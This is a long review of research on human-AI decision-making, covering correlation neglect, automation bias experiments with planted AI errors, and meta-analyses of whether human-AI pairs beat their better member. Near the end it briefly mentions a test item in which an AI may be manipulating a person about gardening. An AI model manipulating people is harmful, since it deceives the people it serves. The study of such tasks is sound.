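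Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, use an example to show how much independent confirmation strengthens a diagnosis. A disease affects one patient in 1,000, and a doctor and an AI each flag 70% of sick patients and 1% of healthy ones. One flag raises the chance of disease to 6.5%, and two independent flags raise it to 83.1%. But suppose the doctor and the AI examine the same X-ray and always flag the same patients. The second flag then adds no information, and the chance stays at 6.5%. A doctor who overlooks the correlation believes the chance is 83.1% and may start treatment.

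Enke and Zimmermann, whom Amin and colleagues cite, found in laboratory experiments that people systematically neglect correlations of this kind. In Amin and colleagues' model, the benefit of AI assistance equals the value of the AI's new information minus a penalty for using it badly. The penalty is zero for an ideal decision-maker, so more information can never hurt her, but for anyone else the penalty can exceed the value of the information.

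*AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) presents a second model from the same group, which applies this to yes-or-no decisions. Each judge has a set of cues, which are small pieces of evidence of equal strength. The overlap, λ, is the share of the AI's cues that the person already has. Trust, β, is the weight she gives the AI's evidence, where 1 means she takes it at face value. A person who neglects correlation adds β times the AI's total evidence to her own total, so she counts the shared cues twice.

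Suppose the radiologist has 350 cues, which make her right 76.0% of the time. She takes the AI's evidence at face value, and the overlap is 0.9. The model's formulas give these results as the AI gains cues:

| AI's cues (shared with her) | AI alone | Pair, if she ignores the overlap | Pair, if she allows for it | Best option if she ignores it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 (9) | 54.8% | 75.8% | 76.1% | Radiologist alone |
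| 100 (90) | 64.7% | 75.1% | 76.3% | Radiologist alone |
| 300 (270) | 74.4% | 76.2% | 76.9% | Pair |
| 380 (342) | 76.9% | 76.8% | 77.2% | AI alone |

From the first row to the second, the AI becomes much more accurate, but the radiologist becomes less accurate. The number of new cues the AI gives her rises from one to 10, but the number she counts twice rises from nine to 90.

Kong and colleagues call the three possible outcomes impairment (the person does best alone), complementarity (the pair does best) and automation (the AI does best alone). With trust at face value, the pair beats the radiologist only if the AI has more than 2λ − 1 times as many cues as she does, here 280 cues. The AI alone beats the pair once it has more than (1 + √(1 + 8λ)) ÷ 4λ times as many as she does, here about 376 cues. A higher overlap brings these two limits closer together until they meet at λ = 1, where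 complementarity disappears.

Impairment is possible only if the overlap is greater than 1 − β/2. Lower trust therefore protects a person from a weak AI that mostly repeats evidence she already has. If the radiologist gave half weight to the AI's evidence, her accuracy in the second row would recover from 75.1% to 75.8%. But when a strong AI has a lot of new evidence, a person with low trust underuses it, and the AI alone overtakes the pair sooner.

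In this example, the radiologist would lose at most 1.3 percentage points even with complete overlap, provided she gave the AI's evidence no more weight than it would deserve on its own. Double-counting can't explain much larger harms unless people also give the AI's evidence far too much weight or stop looking for evidence of their own.

### What workers did with two chatbots

Kong and colleagues then applied their model to ChatBench, a 2025 dataset of online workers answering multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. The workers followed a sequential protocol and rated their confidence before seeing a response from either GPT-4o or the much smaller Llama-3.1-8b. Both language models date from 2024 and are far weaker than the best models of 2026. The analysis covers 315 of the 643 workers and includes only conversations in which the AI gave a definite answer.

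Workers were right 61.2% of the time alone and 82.4% with AI. Those who used GPT-4o reached 85.1%, but automation, meaning GPT-4o's answers without the workers, would have scored 88.4%. The workers ended up right in 51 cases where GPT-4o was wrong, and wrong in 89 cases where it was right. With Llama-3.1-8b, the workers scored 79.5% and the AI alone 78.7%, a difference that could be due to chance.

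Neither AI made the workers worse. According to the model, the workers gave the AI's evidence only 0.285 of the weight it deserved, and at that level of trust an AI would make them worse only if its overlap with them exceeded 86%. One method estimates the overlap at 48% for GPT-4o and 37% for Llama-3.1-8b, while another gives 7% and 13%, which reverses their order. On a scale from 0 to 1 for how well people allow for the overlap, one method gives 0.315 and the other gives 1, which would mean no correlation neglect.

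The study is therefore much better evidence that people trusted these chatbots too little than that they counted evidence twice. Even the figure of 0.285 needs some caution, because Kong and colleagues measured the strength of the AI's evidence by how often it answered each question correctly in up to 50 attempts. The workers saw only one conversation, so some of their apparent undertrust may come from having less information than the model assumes.

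The paper also simulates a rule for settling disagreements, which chooses whichever answer is more likely to be right given the worker's confidence and the AI's success rate on that question. The rule chose GPT-4o's answer in 92% of disagreements, whereas the workers chose it in 70%. Following the rule would have raised the workers' accuracy to 87.7%, still below that of GPT-4o alone. With Llama-3.1-8b, the rule was 1.4 percentage points less accurate than the workers, probably because they could read the AI's reasoning and sometimes see that it was wrong. Nobody could use this exact rule on new questions, because calculating the AI's success rate requires the correct answers.

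### What the theory takes for granted

All these results depend on knowing the error rates. The hospital has to estimate the weights, and forecasters have often found that a simple average beats weights that should have been optimal. *Corrected Forecast Combinations* (2026) still describes the theoretically best weights as performing poorly in practice.

Claeskens and colleagues explain this by treating the weight as uncertain. If its errors are independent of the measurements, they increase the combined variance by the variance of the weight times the variance of the difference between the two measurements. In the nodule example with r = 0, the variance of the difference is 5. If the hospital's estimate of the weight is typically off by 0.2, the combined variance rises by 0.04 × 5 = 0.2, which cancels the entire benefit of including the radiologist.

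This problem is easy to solve if the errors are stable. Measurements of 64 nodules of known width would typically get the weight right to within about 0.05, and the loss would be negligible. The greater danger is that the hospital estimates the weight once and then installs a new version of the software or starts to see different patients. Yes-or-no decisions about a rare disease need far more cases, because the hospital must observe how often both judges miss the same patient, which can't be worked out from each judge's separate accuracy figures. Amin and colleagues cite a proof by Peng, Garg and Kleinberg that, except under restrictive conditions, no rule can reliably improve on both judges without data on how their predictions are related.

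The theory also assumes that behaviour is stable. In the theory, a radiologist collects the same evidence with or without the software, and can go wrong only in how she combines it. But the radiologists in the pulmonary embolism study changed how they treated the AI over time, and a complacent radiologist collects less evidence. This raises her own error rate, and the hospital can't detect the rise from measurements it took before the software arrived. Keeping her judgment separate from the software's, as in an ensemble, avoids most of this problem.

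Finally, the formulas measure error as distance from the truth, so they need one agreed truth. Nodule widths meet this condition better than many decisions do. About one in seven of the ChatBench answers that Kong and colleagues analysed were to moral questions, which they scored against a single correct letter. Here, a person's "error" may be a reasonable disagreement with whoever wrote the answer key. A similar problem arises when a panel of doctors supplies the ground truth. If the panel and the radiologist make the same mistake, she is scored as correct and software that gave the right answer is scored as wrong.

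### As AI becomes more accurate

If the software's standard deviation falls from 1 mm to 0.5 mm while the radiologist's stays at 2 mm, the correlation between their errors must be below 0.25, instead of 0.5, for her estimate to get any positive weight. Even if their errors are unrelated, including her estimate now reduces the variance by only 6%, down from 20%. If the software's standard deviation falls to 0.2 mm, the reduction is 1%. When an AI is more accurate than people, they can improve by always following it, and *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* asks why a person should then take part at all, other than for ethical or legal reasons.

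Amin and colleagues go further and call automation "ultimately unavoidable" if AI keeps improving and people don't get better at using it. This conclusion depends on their model keeping the overlap constant as the AI gains cues, which means the AI eventually has nearly all of the person's cues. In the example above, by the time the AI alone outperforms the pair, it has about 97% of the radiologist's cues.

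Suppose instead that 100 of her 350 cues come from talking to the patient and never reach the software. The software can draw on a pool of 500 cues, which includes her other 250. Once it uses all 500, the software alone is right 80.1% of the time. The pair is right 80.9% of the time even if she counts the shared cues twice, and 82.3% if she allows for the overlap. The software has no more cues to gain, so automation never becomes the best option.

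Her future usefulness therefore depends on whether she has information the software lacks. If a hospital gives the software a transcript of her conversation with the patient, the software could become more accurate and she could become redundant. Steyvers et al. and Amin et al. both suggest designing AI to differ from people, for instance by training it to predict what people miss. This could make the pair more accurate even if it didn't improve the AI's own score.

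## Laboratory experiments on over-reliance

The theory of combined judgments assumes that a radiologist collects the same evidence whether or not software is assisting her. Experimenters test this by deliberately giving people wrong advice and observing how they respond.

### Planting the errors

In a hospital, it is hard to tell how much AI software misleads doctors. The software often makes mistakes on scans that are difficult for everyone, and the doctors who like using it may differ from those who don't.

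Experimenters randomly assign volunteers to work with or without AI advice, so that the groups differ systematically only in whether they receive it. They insert errors into the advice to get many cases where it is wrong, and score these separately from the cases where it is right.

Suppose volunteers get 70% of cases right without advice, 90% with correct advice, and 40% with wrong advice. Correct advice then raises accuracy by 20 points, and wrong advice lowers it by 30. Without the unaided group, the experimenter would see only the 50-point gap between correct and wrong advice, and might mistake all of it for harm. A single overall score would depend heavily on how many errors she chose to plant in the advice.

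### Students and pilots in simulated cockpits

Skitka's flight simulation, published with Mosier and Mark Burdick in 1999, had all these features. Eighty students used a joystick to follow a moving target while watching a map and a set of gauges. They pressed a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point. Half of them also had an automated aid that announced these events and told them what to do. The experimenters warned them that the aid could be wrong but said the gauges were always right.

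The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events and gave a wrong instruction on another six. According to Aviation Today's *safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000), students with the aid missed 41% of the unannounced events, compared with 3% for the unaided group, and followed 65% of the wrong instructions, even though their gauges showed the errors. In Skitka's report to NASA, only one student followed none of the six wrong instructions, and nearly a quarter followed all of them.

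The aid still raised the average score from 83.7 to 88.7 events out of 100. On the 88 events where the aid was right, accuracy rose from about 82% to 94%. On the other 12, the published scores imply that accuracy fell from about 99% to 47%. If the students had responded to the aid in the same way whatever its error rate, it would have lowered the average score once it was wrong on more than about a fifth of events.

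The attention the students saved didn't help them follow the target more accurately than the unaided group, and they found the task just as difficult. Students who said the aid let them off-load responsibility made more errors of both kinds.

Professional pilots made commission errors too. On simulated flights, the alert system falsely reported an engine fire. The experimenters had reminded the pilots that five other indicators could confirm a fire, yet nearly all of them shut the engine down. On a later questionnaire, the same pilots said that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire.

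### Radiologists and planted suggestions

Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The suggestions were fake, and 12 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that inexperienced readers were right on about 80% of mammograms when the suggestion was correct and about 20% when it was wrong, while the most experienced readers' accuracy fell from 82% to 46%.

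These falls overstate the harm from wrong suggestions, because they are measured against performance with correct suggestions. The inexperienced readers probably reached 80% partly because correct suggestions helped them, and the figures don't show how well they would have read the same mammograms alone.

*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025) reports an experiment in which nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulges in an artery) on 20 brain scans, once with AI and once without. On scans where the AI had marked an aneurysm that wasn't there, inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the AI but in 7 of 30 with it. The count fell from 18 to 14 for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 for very experienced readers.

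Experienced people seem less likely to be misled by AI errors, probably because they have evidence of their own to weigh against the AI's. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, misleading output nearly halved the accuracy of early-stage residents on malignant breast cases, while the accuracy of residents who had completed a breast imaging rotation stayed about the same. But experience does not reliably prevent these mistakes. In Dratsch's study, even the most experienced readers misread more than half of the mammograms that came with a wrong AI suggestion.

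Small studies can make the difference between trainees and experienced clinicians look clearer than it is. *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* (Leroy, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports that when the AI tool was wrong, trainees were right 0% of the time, compared with 67% for fully trained clinicians. But the published percentages imply that these figures come from four decisions by trainees and six by clinicians.

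### When the adviser is a chatbot

The review *Augmentation or erosion?* appraises a randomised trial in which physicians received advice from a language model, with errors deliberately planted in some cases. The wrong advice misled the physicians even though they had all been trained in AI literacy. The comparison group received advice without planted errors, so the trial measures the effect of the errors but can't show whether the physicians would have done better without AI. The review describes such evidence of harm as coming from single or limited studies, which don't establish how large or lasting the effect is.

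*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) reports three experiments in which 1,372 participants answered questions adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, whose puzzles have a tempting wrong answer. (If a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball, the ball costs five cents, though many people say ten.) Some participants worked without AI, while others could consult a chatbot that had hidden instructions to answer some questions correctly and others incorrectly.

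Participants chose to consult the chatbot on more than half of the questions. In the first experiment, access to the chatbot raised accuracy by 25 percentage points when it was right and lowered accuracy by 15 points when it was wrong. Using it also made people more confident, even after errors. Neither time pressure nor payment with feedback on each answer removed the pattern.

Kyle Orland's Ars Technica article, *"Cognitive surrender" leads AI users to abandon logical thinking, research finds*, emphasises a more dramatic finding from the same experiments, that people accepted faulty answers 73.2% of the time. Many of them would have fallen for the tempting answer without the chatbot, so the 15-point drop is a better measure of the chatbot's effect.

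Shaw and Nave use "cognitive surrender" to mean adopting an AI's output with minimal scrutiny. They distinguish it from using a calculator, where someone hands over one step and keeps control of the rest. But copying an AI's mistake doesn't show how hard a person thought, since someone who checked the answer and missed the error would give the same answer. People who trusted AI more and enjoyed thinking less were more likely to follow it, which suggests minimal scrutiny, but only indirectly.

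### Giving up "I don't know"

Experiments that score only right and wrong answers don't measure how often people decline to answer. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) studied this in five experiments with 3,132 participants, reported in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*. They asked about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*, and chose a language model that nearly always answered these questions incorrectly. In one experiment, people declined to answer 44% of the time without AI and 3% of the time when they could ask it.

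Three of the experiments also varied whether pay depended on accuracy. Some participants gained ten cents for a right answer, lost ten cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining to answer.

| Experiment | Paid for accuracy? | "I don't know": without AI, with AI | Correct: without AI, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2: advice on request | No | 17%, 1% | 28%, 10% |
| 2: advice on request | Yes | 21%, 2% | 33%, 17% |
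| 3: as before, with the payment rule repeated at every question | No | 32%, 2% | 28%, 11% |
| 3: as before, with the payment rule repeated at every question | Yes | 41%, 8% | 27%, 16% |
| 4: advice shown automatically | No | 35%, 1% | 27%, 7% |
| 4: advice shown automatically | Yes | 39%, 7% | 27%, 14% |

Among the unpaid participants, pooled together, access to AI cut correct answers from 27.5% to 9.2%. On about 18 of every 100 questions, therefore, people who would have been right without AI gave a wrong answer or none, so the AI did more than supply wrong answers where people had none. In the second experiment, which asked about confidence, the unpaid participants' average rating rose from 30 out of 100 without AI to 76 with it.

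Payment made people ask for advice a little less often and get more answers right, but they still did much worse than people without AI. Under the payment rule in the third experiment, the average participant with AI would have lost about six cents a question, and the average participant without it about half a cent.

Contrary to Marcoccia and colleagues' argument, the fact that the advice was usually wrong doesn't rule out sensible delegation, because the participants didn't know that it was wrong. When a right answer gains as much as a wrong one loses, answering has a positive expected return whenever the chance of being right is above 50%. Paid participants with AI rated their confidence at 73.5 out of 100. If they really believed that, they were right to answer, and their mistake was to expect a chatbot to give the turtle's colour correctly.

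The experiments are therefore better evidence that fluent answers inflate confidence than that people stop monitoring their own uncertainty. Marcoccia and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested whether people stop answering "I don't know" to the same degree when the AI is usually correct. With such an AI, giving an answer would often be better than saying "I don't know".

### When nobody plants the errors

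In *Characterizing Rhetorical Misalignment in Decision-Making with Language Models*, Cheng, Chan and colleagues (2026) studied how people use language models' analyses, without altering the models' mistakes. They recruited 162 people who reported medical training or clinical experience to answer questions from the US medical licensing examination. Participants answered each question, read an analysis by one of eight models and answered again. Their accuracy rose from 45.7% to 57.5%, although the models were wrong on 35% of the trials.

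Averaged across the models, participants switched from a right answer to a wrong one on only 2.81% of trials. This figure is low partly because it includes trials where the participant's first answer was already wrong. Among participants who were right at first and then read a mistaken analysis, 10.3% switched to a wrong answer, which is still far below the losses in Dratsch's experiment. Committing to an answer first and seeing the correct answer after every question may have protected these participants.

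Most of the harmful switches, 19 of them, came after a model had given the right answer. The published rates imply that only about nine came after a wrong answer. Cheng and colleagues attribute the switches after right answers to how the models worded their analyses. One participant abandoned a correct answer after fixating on a phrase about the cell cycle in an analysis of cervical cancer. But some participants may just have had second thoughts, like the doctors in the eardrum study.

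### Attempts to reduce over-reliance

Telling people about automation bias helps a little. In a second experiment, Skitka gave 144 students different kinds of training. Those who learned about omission and commission errors followed an average of 2.59 of six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training, but they missed just as many events that the automation didn't announce. Telling students that they must verify every instruction had no measurable effect, and neither did adding the word "Verify" to the instruction itself. Adding a second crew member, who shared the monitoring but also had arithmetic problems to solve, didn't help either. Hospitals that rely on a second reader as a safeguard should probably check whether that reader also sees the software's output.

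Researchers have tested explanations more than any other remedy for over-reliance. Bansal and colleagues (2021) found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's answer whether or not it was right. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) gives a more hopeful account, in which people weigh the effort of checking an answer against what they gain from it, so an explanation helps if it makes checking easy. For example, an arrow pointing to a suspected clot lets a radiologist look for herself, while a paragraph about why clots are dangerous doesn't help her check the AI's answer.

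Showing a language model's reasoning doesn't necessarily make its errors easier to catch. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* (2025), physicians diagnosed cases alone, then with a model's answer, then with its reasoning as well. When the model's answer was biased, their own answers often stayed the same or got worse, and seeing the reasoning didn't reduce the effect. The estimates are very imprecise, with one confidence interval for the odds ratio running from about 6 to nearly 5,900. The physicians tended to rate the biased answers poorly, so they may have noticed something was wrong but been unable to work out the right diagnosis.

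Another approach, cognitive forcing, tries to interrupt fast, intuitive judgment so that people deliberate before relying on the AI. *Thinking Twice* (2026) gives examples such as requiring a decision before the advice appears or adding a delay. But a radiologist who has committed to "no clot" and then sees the AI flag one may use the extra thought to defend her first answer rather than reconsider the scan. Guo and colleagues' reanalysis of the re-arrest experiment is consistent with this worry, because people who answered first followed the AI at a better overall rate but were slightly worse at choosing when to follow it.

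Making people ask for advice is a milder intervention, and Marcoccia's experiments suggest it has little effect. When advice was available only on request, unpaid participants in the third experiment requested it for an average of 5.27 of the six questions. They answered 11% correctly, compared with 7% in the fourth experiment, where the advice appeared automatically.

Forcing people to think helps them catch an error only if they know enough to recognise it. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that gaps in knowledge contribute to diagnostic failure about as much as cognitive biases do, and that training aimed only at biases has had inconsistent results.

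Displaying the AI's uncertainty could supply some of the missing information. Leroy and colleagues cite evidence that uncertainty cues can bring people's trust closer to the AI's actual reliability. As with a deferral rule, this works only if the uncertainty is higher when the AI is more likely to be wrong. A display that always showed low uncertainty would worsen over-reliance, while constant high uncertainty would lead people to reject good advice.

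People can also learn about an AI's limits by watching it fail. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026), 577 people saw ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram, of which one, three or five failed. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves and win 50 cents if it succeeded. The average bid fell from 27 cents after one failure to 24 after three and 21 after five.

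The fall of six cents is small. Someone who cared only about average winnings and expected the success rate she had just seen would bid up to 45 cents after one failure and 25 after five, a fall of 20 cents. Having to write their own instructions for the tool gave participants a reason to bid less, but doesn't easily explain why they reacted so weakly to the failures. They also reacted about equally to failures on easy and hard diagrams. Showing people errors may therefore make them a little warier of the tool in general without teaching them where to expect its mistakes.

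Advice that flatters people may also discourage them from checking it, because it agrees with them. Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, separated agreement with a person's decision from agreement with their reasons. They measured the values of 121 people and showed them eight everyday dilemmas, such as whether to attend a close friend's birthday or prepare for a presentation at work. One AI adviser recommended the option the person's values favoured and justified it by appealing to those values. Another recommended the same option for other reasons, and a third appealed to the person's values but recommended the other option.

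Participants most often chose to consult the adviser that shared their values and opposed the favoured decision (40% of the time). That preference weakened when they considered delegating work to the advisers. The share who wanted no adviser rose from 12% for consultation to 38% for letting an adviser act on their behalf.

This suggests that people would tolerate an adviser that challenges them, at least if it seems to share their values. It doesn't show that such an adviser would reduce over-reliance, because Park and colleagues measured preferences and the dilemmas had no right answers. They also inferred each person's favoured decision from a questionnaire about values, so some of the "opposing" advice may have matched what the person wanted to do.

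### From the laboratory to the workplace

Planted errors are usually far more common than real ones. The aid in Skitka's experiment was wrong on 12% of events, Dratsch's fake AI on 30% of the 40 mammograms that included its errors, and Marcoccia's chatbot on nearly every question. Overall accuracy in these experiments is therefore a poor guide to accuracy in a hospital whose software is wrong on 2% of scans. Separate scores for when the AI was right and when it was wrong are more useful, because they can be reweighted to match a different error rate. At Dratsch's error rate, the most experienced readers would average about 71% accuracy, but if they behaved the same way with software that was wrong 2% of the time, they would average nearly 82%.

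People who see frequent AI errors in a laboratory experiment probably behave differently from people whose AI rarely errs at work. Frequent errors give participants a chance to notice that the AI is unreliable. A radiologist who has seen hundreds of correct outputs in a row has little reason to expect the next one to be wrong. An hour-long experiment with frequent errors can therefore overstate how often over-reliance does damage and understate how likely a person is to miss any particular error.

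Simulated AI creates a different problem, because the experimenter decides where the errors fall. Real software tends to fail on difficult cases, where a radiologist using it may not know the answer either. If an experimenter plants errors on easy cases, people will catch more of them than they would at work. They will catch fewer if the errors are unusually persuasive, or if the questions were picked because the AI fails on them. Marcoccia and colleagues found that several newer models often answered their film questions correctly, although all of them failed on the hardest one. Their results are evidence of how people treat a confident answer, but not of how often a current chatbot would mislead them.

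Low stakes and inexperienced volunteers may also inflate over-reliance. Ten cents was enough to make people a little more careful, and a doctor who could harm a patient has much more to lose. But she also has other patients waiting, which limits her time on each scan. The pilots who shut down a healthy engine in a simulator were professionals who knew the rule for diagnosing a fire, and they broke it even though checking the other indicators would have taken only a glance.

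## Experiments on whether human-AI teams and groups outperform their members

Skitka's students did better with their automated aid than without it, but they barely beat the aid itself. Few experimenters compare the team with the AI, because they would have to score the AI alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that did score it alone, reported in 74 papers published between January 2020 and June 2023.

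### The better member as the baseline

For each experiment, Vaccaro and her co-authors took the average score of people alone, of the AI alone and of the two together. They used the higher of the first two averages as the baseline. They divided the difference between the pair's average and this baseline by the standard deviation of the scores, with a correction for small samples. The result is an effect size called Hedges' g.

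The radiologist alone reads 85 of 100 scans correctly, the software reads 92, and the two together read 90. If scores have a standard deviation of five scans, the pair's g is about 1.0 against the radiologist and −0.4 against the software. This scale lets one analysis cover experiments on house prices and bird photographs. But g also depends on how much participants' scores vary. With a standard deviation of ten scans, the same two-scan shortfall against the software would give a g of only −0.2.

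Across all the experiments, human-AI pairs beat people alone by 0.64 but fell short of the better member by 0.23. On average, there was therefore augmentation but not complementarity (which the paper calls synergy).

| Experiments | Pair compared with its better member (g) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| Decision tasks | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| Creation tasks | 0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
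| People better than the AI | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| AI better than people | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

In decision tasks, people chose from a fixed set of options, while in creation tasks they produced something open-ended, such as a text or an image. Only 34 of the 370 results came from creation tasks, and the average gain in those results could be due to chance. The evidence that the two kinds of task differ is stronger than the evidence for that gain.

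The relative ability of the person and the AI mattered most. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with experiments by Cabrera and colleagues, who used the same design for several tasks and an AI that was right 73% of the time in each. People sorting fake hotel reviews from real ones scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, which was worse than if they had always copied it. People classifying birds scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI. Following the AI on a random share of cases would have given them a score between 73% and 81%, so they must have been choosing fairly well when to follow it. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

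Explanations and confidence statements from the AI made no measurable difference. Dividing the work didn't either, but only three experiments had assigned separate subtasks to the person and the AI in advance. In over 95% of the systems, a person received the AI's input and then made the final decision. The average loss therefore reflects that arrangement, and AI systems that are now several years old.

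Choosing the better member after seeing the scores also makes the test slightly too hard. If people and AI are equally good, one will still score higher by chance, and the pair then has to beat that inflated score. This bias is unlikely to explain a loss as large as −0.54.

Most of these studies used a single measure such as accuracy, which is a bigger problem for safety because a pair that makes more mistakes than the AI alone can still be safer if the person prevents rare fatal mistakes. The experiments also varied so much that the average effect of −0.23 is a poor prediction for any particular hospital.

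### Whether newer studies change the picture

The loss might have been shrinking by the end of the period. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on human oversight of AI, notes that the 2024 analysis found no overall gain or loss in studies from 2022 and 2023.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, have since repeated the analysis for generative AI, using 1,955 results from 420 papers. Human-AI pairs beat people alone by 0.53 but fell short of the better member working alone by 0.35. Only 171 of the results, from 54 experiments, included a score for the AI alone. Excluding eight outlying experiments reduces the shortfall against the better member to 0.20.

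One of the more hopeful findings from 2024 looks weaker in the new data. In the earlier analysis, human-AI pairs beat both members when the human was stronger than the AI. In the newer one, pairs clearly outperformed people when the AI was stronger, but not when the human was. Dividing the work was now associated with better results, but this is only a correlation, and the paper tested many others without correcting for multiple comparisons.

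AI agents did the searching, screening and data extraction for the new analysis. The researchers checked 30 papers at each stage, and a model from another company rechecked 30 more, finding no wrong means, standard deviations or sample sizes. These audits are small for a collection of this size, and they can't show how many eligible studies the agents missed.

In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) object that the original experiments gave people little chance to learn. They reexamined the same 74 papers and found that a typical study had one session of about 30 trials, with no practice and no feedback on the right answers. Ten papers included conditions with feedback. The average effect in those conditions was 0.12, compared with −0.17 in the rest, though neither figure is clearly different from zero.

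The contrast was sharper when the AI gave explanations, with a g of −0.31 without feedback and 0.30 with it. Berger and colleagues conclude that explanations help mainly when people can find out how reliable the AI is. This is plausible, but the positive figure is based on only 24 results, its interval includes zero, and none of the studies randomly assigned people to get feedback or not. Radiologists also seldom learn within seconds whether they were right, so studies with immediate feedback may be more useful for deciding how to train them than for predicting how they will perform at work.

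Gor and colleagues' trivia players did better with AI teammates than either did alone, and their error rate fell from 28% to 18% over the rounds. But the organisers had commissioned questions on which each side's strengths would make up for the other's weaknesses, so the tournament shows that complementarity is possible when the task is designed for it.

In medicine, AI can also improve a doctor's performance without the pair outperforming the AI alone. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* summarises Liu and colleagues' meta-analysis of 52 healthcare studies, in which AI generally improved clinicians' performance, but pairs outperformed both members less often than expected. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a 2026 review of 140 studies, found that most reported benefits for the team, usually in short-term task performance rather than patient outcomes.

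### Helping people check an AI's facts

Since human-AI pairs tend to do worse than the AI alone when the AI is stronger, one remedy is to give people only the cases where the AI is weak. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues tested this at Google DeepMind in *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), using 1,918 sentences from answers by the chatbot Gemini. Online workers judged whether each sentence was accurate, as did an AI system that could search the web. The AI was right on 87.7% of the sentences, and a majority vote of the workers was right on 80.6%.

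The AI judged each sentence up to 50 times, and its confidence was the share of attempts that agreed. On the 280 sentences where confidence was 62% or lower, the workers were right 71.3% of the time and the AI 60.5%. Using the workers' verdicts for those sentences and the AI's for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. The researchers picked the 62% cut-off because it worked well on these same sentences, so the gain may be a little smaller on new ones.

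They then randomly assigned workers to ten versions of the task. One group had no help, and the others saw different parts of the AI's output. On the low-confidence sentences, only one version clearly improved accuracy over working without help, from 69.3% to 73.3%. That version showed the search results and selected quotations, but not the AI's reasoning or verdict.

Unaided workers were right on 71.3% of the sentences that the AI had judged correctly and 61.5% of those it had judged incorrectly. Workers who saw only the AI's evidence scored 79.3% and 64.0%, though the overall scores imply that the first gain was nearer five points than eight. Workers who also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict scored 86% when it was right but did worse than unaided workers when it was wrong, and the gain and the loss roughly cancelled out. A debate version, which showed two opposing AI arguments, neither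 helped nor hurt, perhaps because people ignored it.

A further group of workers, who were shown evidence, raised the combined system's accuracy to 91.3%. The paper attributes this improvement to the evidence, but many of these workers may have done the task before. In a later wave, the combined system reached 90.3% accuracy with practised workers who had no help, even with fewer votes per sentence, so practice may explain much of the improvement. By then, showing the evidence no longer made a measurable difference, and showing the AI's full output with its confidence made people less accurate. A hospital that tests an interface on newcomers may therefore need to test it again a few months later.

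### A wider set of tasks

Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) tested whether this approach works beyond fact-checking in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*. Jain also led this study, which used 1,886 questions on expert knowledge, facts, long texts and spotting deception. More than 420 online workers and GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025, answered them.

On the test questions, the model scored 68.9% and a majority vote of the workers scored 49.9%. Combining them by confidence gave 69.3%, a gain of 0.4 points that the study was far too small to distinguish from chance. The workers were right and the model wrong on only 8.9% of questions, so even a perfect way of choosing between them could have added at most about nine points. The model's confidence poorly predicted which questions those were. On the deception questions, its confidence was no better than chance at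 separating its right answers from its wrong ones.

Another difference is that low confidence in the fact-checking study picked out sentences that people judged more accurately than the AI did, while here it mostly picked out hard questions. On 122 of these questions, the workers scored 28.4% and the model scored 37.7%.

Xu and colleagues tried to help workers by showing them the model's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. Accuracy on the 122 questions rose to 38.3%. It rose by 17.4 points, or about eight more correct answers, on the 46 questions where the model's own answer was right. On the 76 where it was wrong, accuracy rose by 5.3 points, or about four more correct answers, a gain that could be due to chance.

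Xu and colleagues take this as evidence of over-reliance. But people did not do worse on the questions the model got wrong, so the result shows a lack of benefit more than harm. People could have gained more, because the second suggestion was sometimes correct, but they tended to fix on the first and discount the second.

The other method had the model split each question into subtasks and pass those it was unsure of to a person. On the long reading questions, accuracy rose by 25 points, but the model passed only 0.5% of the subtasks to people. On graduate-level science questions, accuracy fell by 41.7 points. These figures are rough because there were only about 15 questions per source.

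The method made no difference on deception, for a reason that would also apply to a larger sample. When the model was given a conversation in which an AI might be manipulating someone about gardening, it produced subtasks about gardening, so no one was asked whether the AI was manipulating the person.

### Why separate answers can be worth more

Suppose two radiologists and an AI system each read 80% of difficult scans correctly, and their mistakes are unrelated. A majority vote of the three is then right on 89.6% of scans. Now suppose the radiologists see the AI's answer first, and each copies it on a random half of the scans and reads the rest independently. Each is still right 80% of the time, but the vote is right on only 82.4% of scans. Testing each radiologist's accuracy would show no change, even though the group has lost most of the benefit of having three readers.

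Pooling separate answers avoids this loss. It also allows the answers to be weighted by a fixed rule rather than by a person who may trust the software too much or too little. Berger and colleagues describe the evidence for complementarity as strong when a statistical rule combines independent judgments, but mixed when people interact with an AI.

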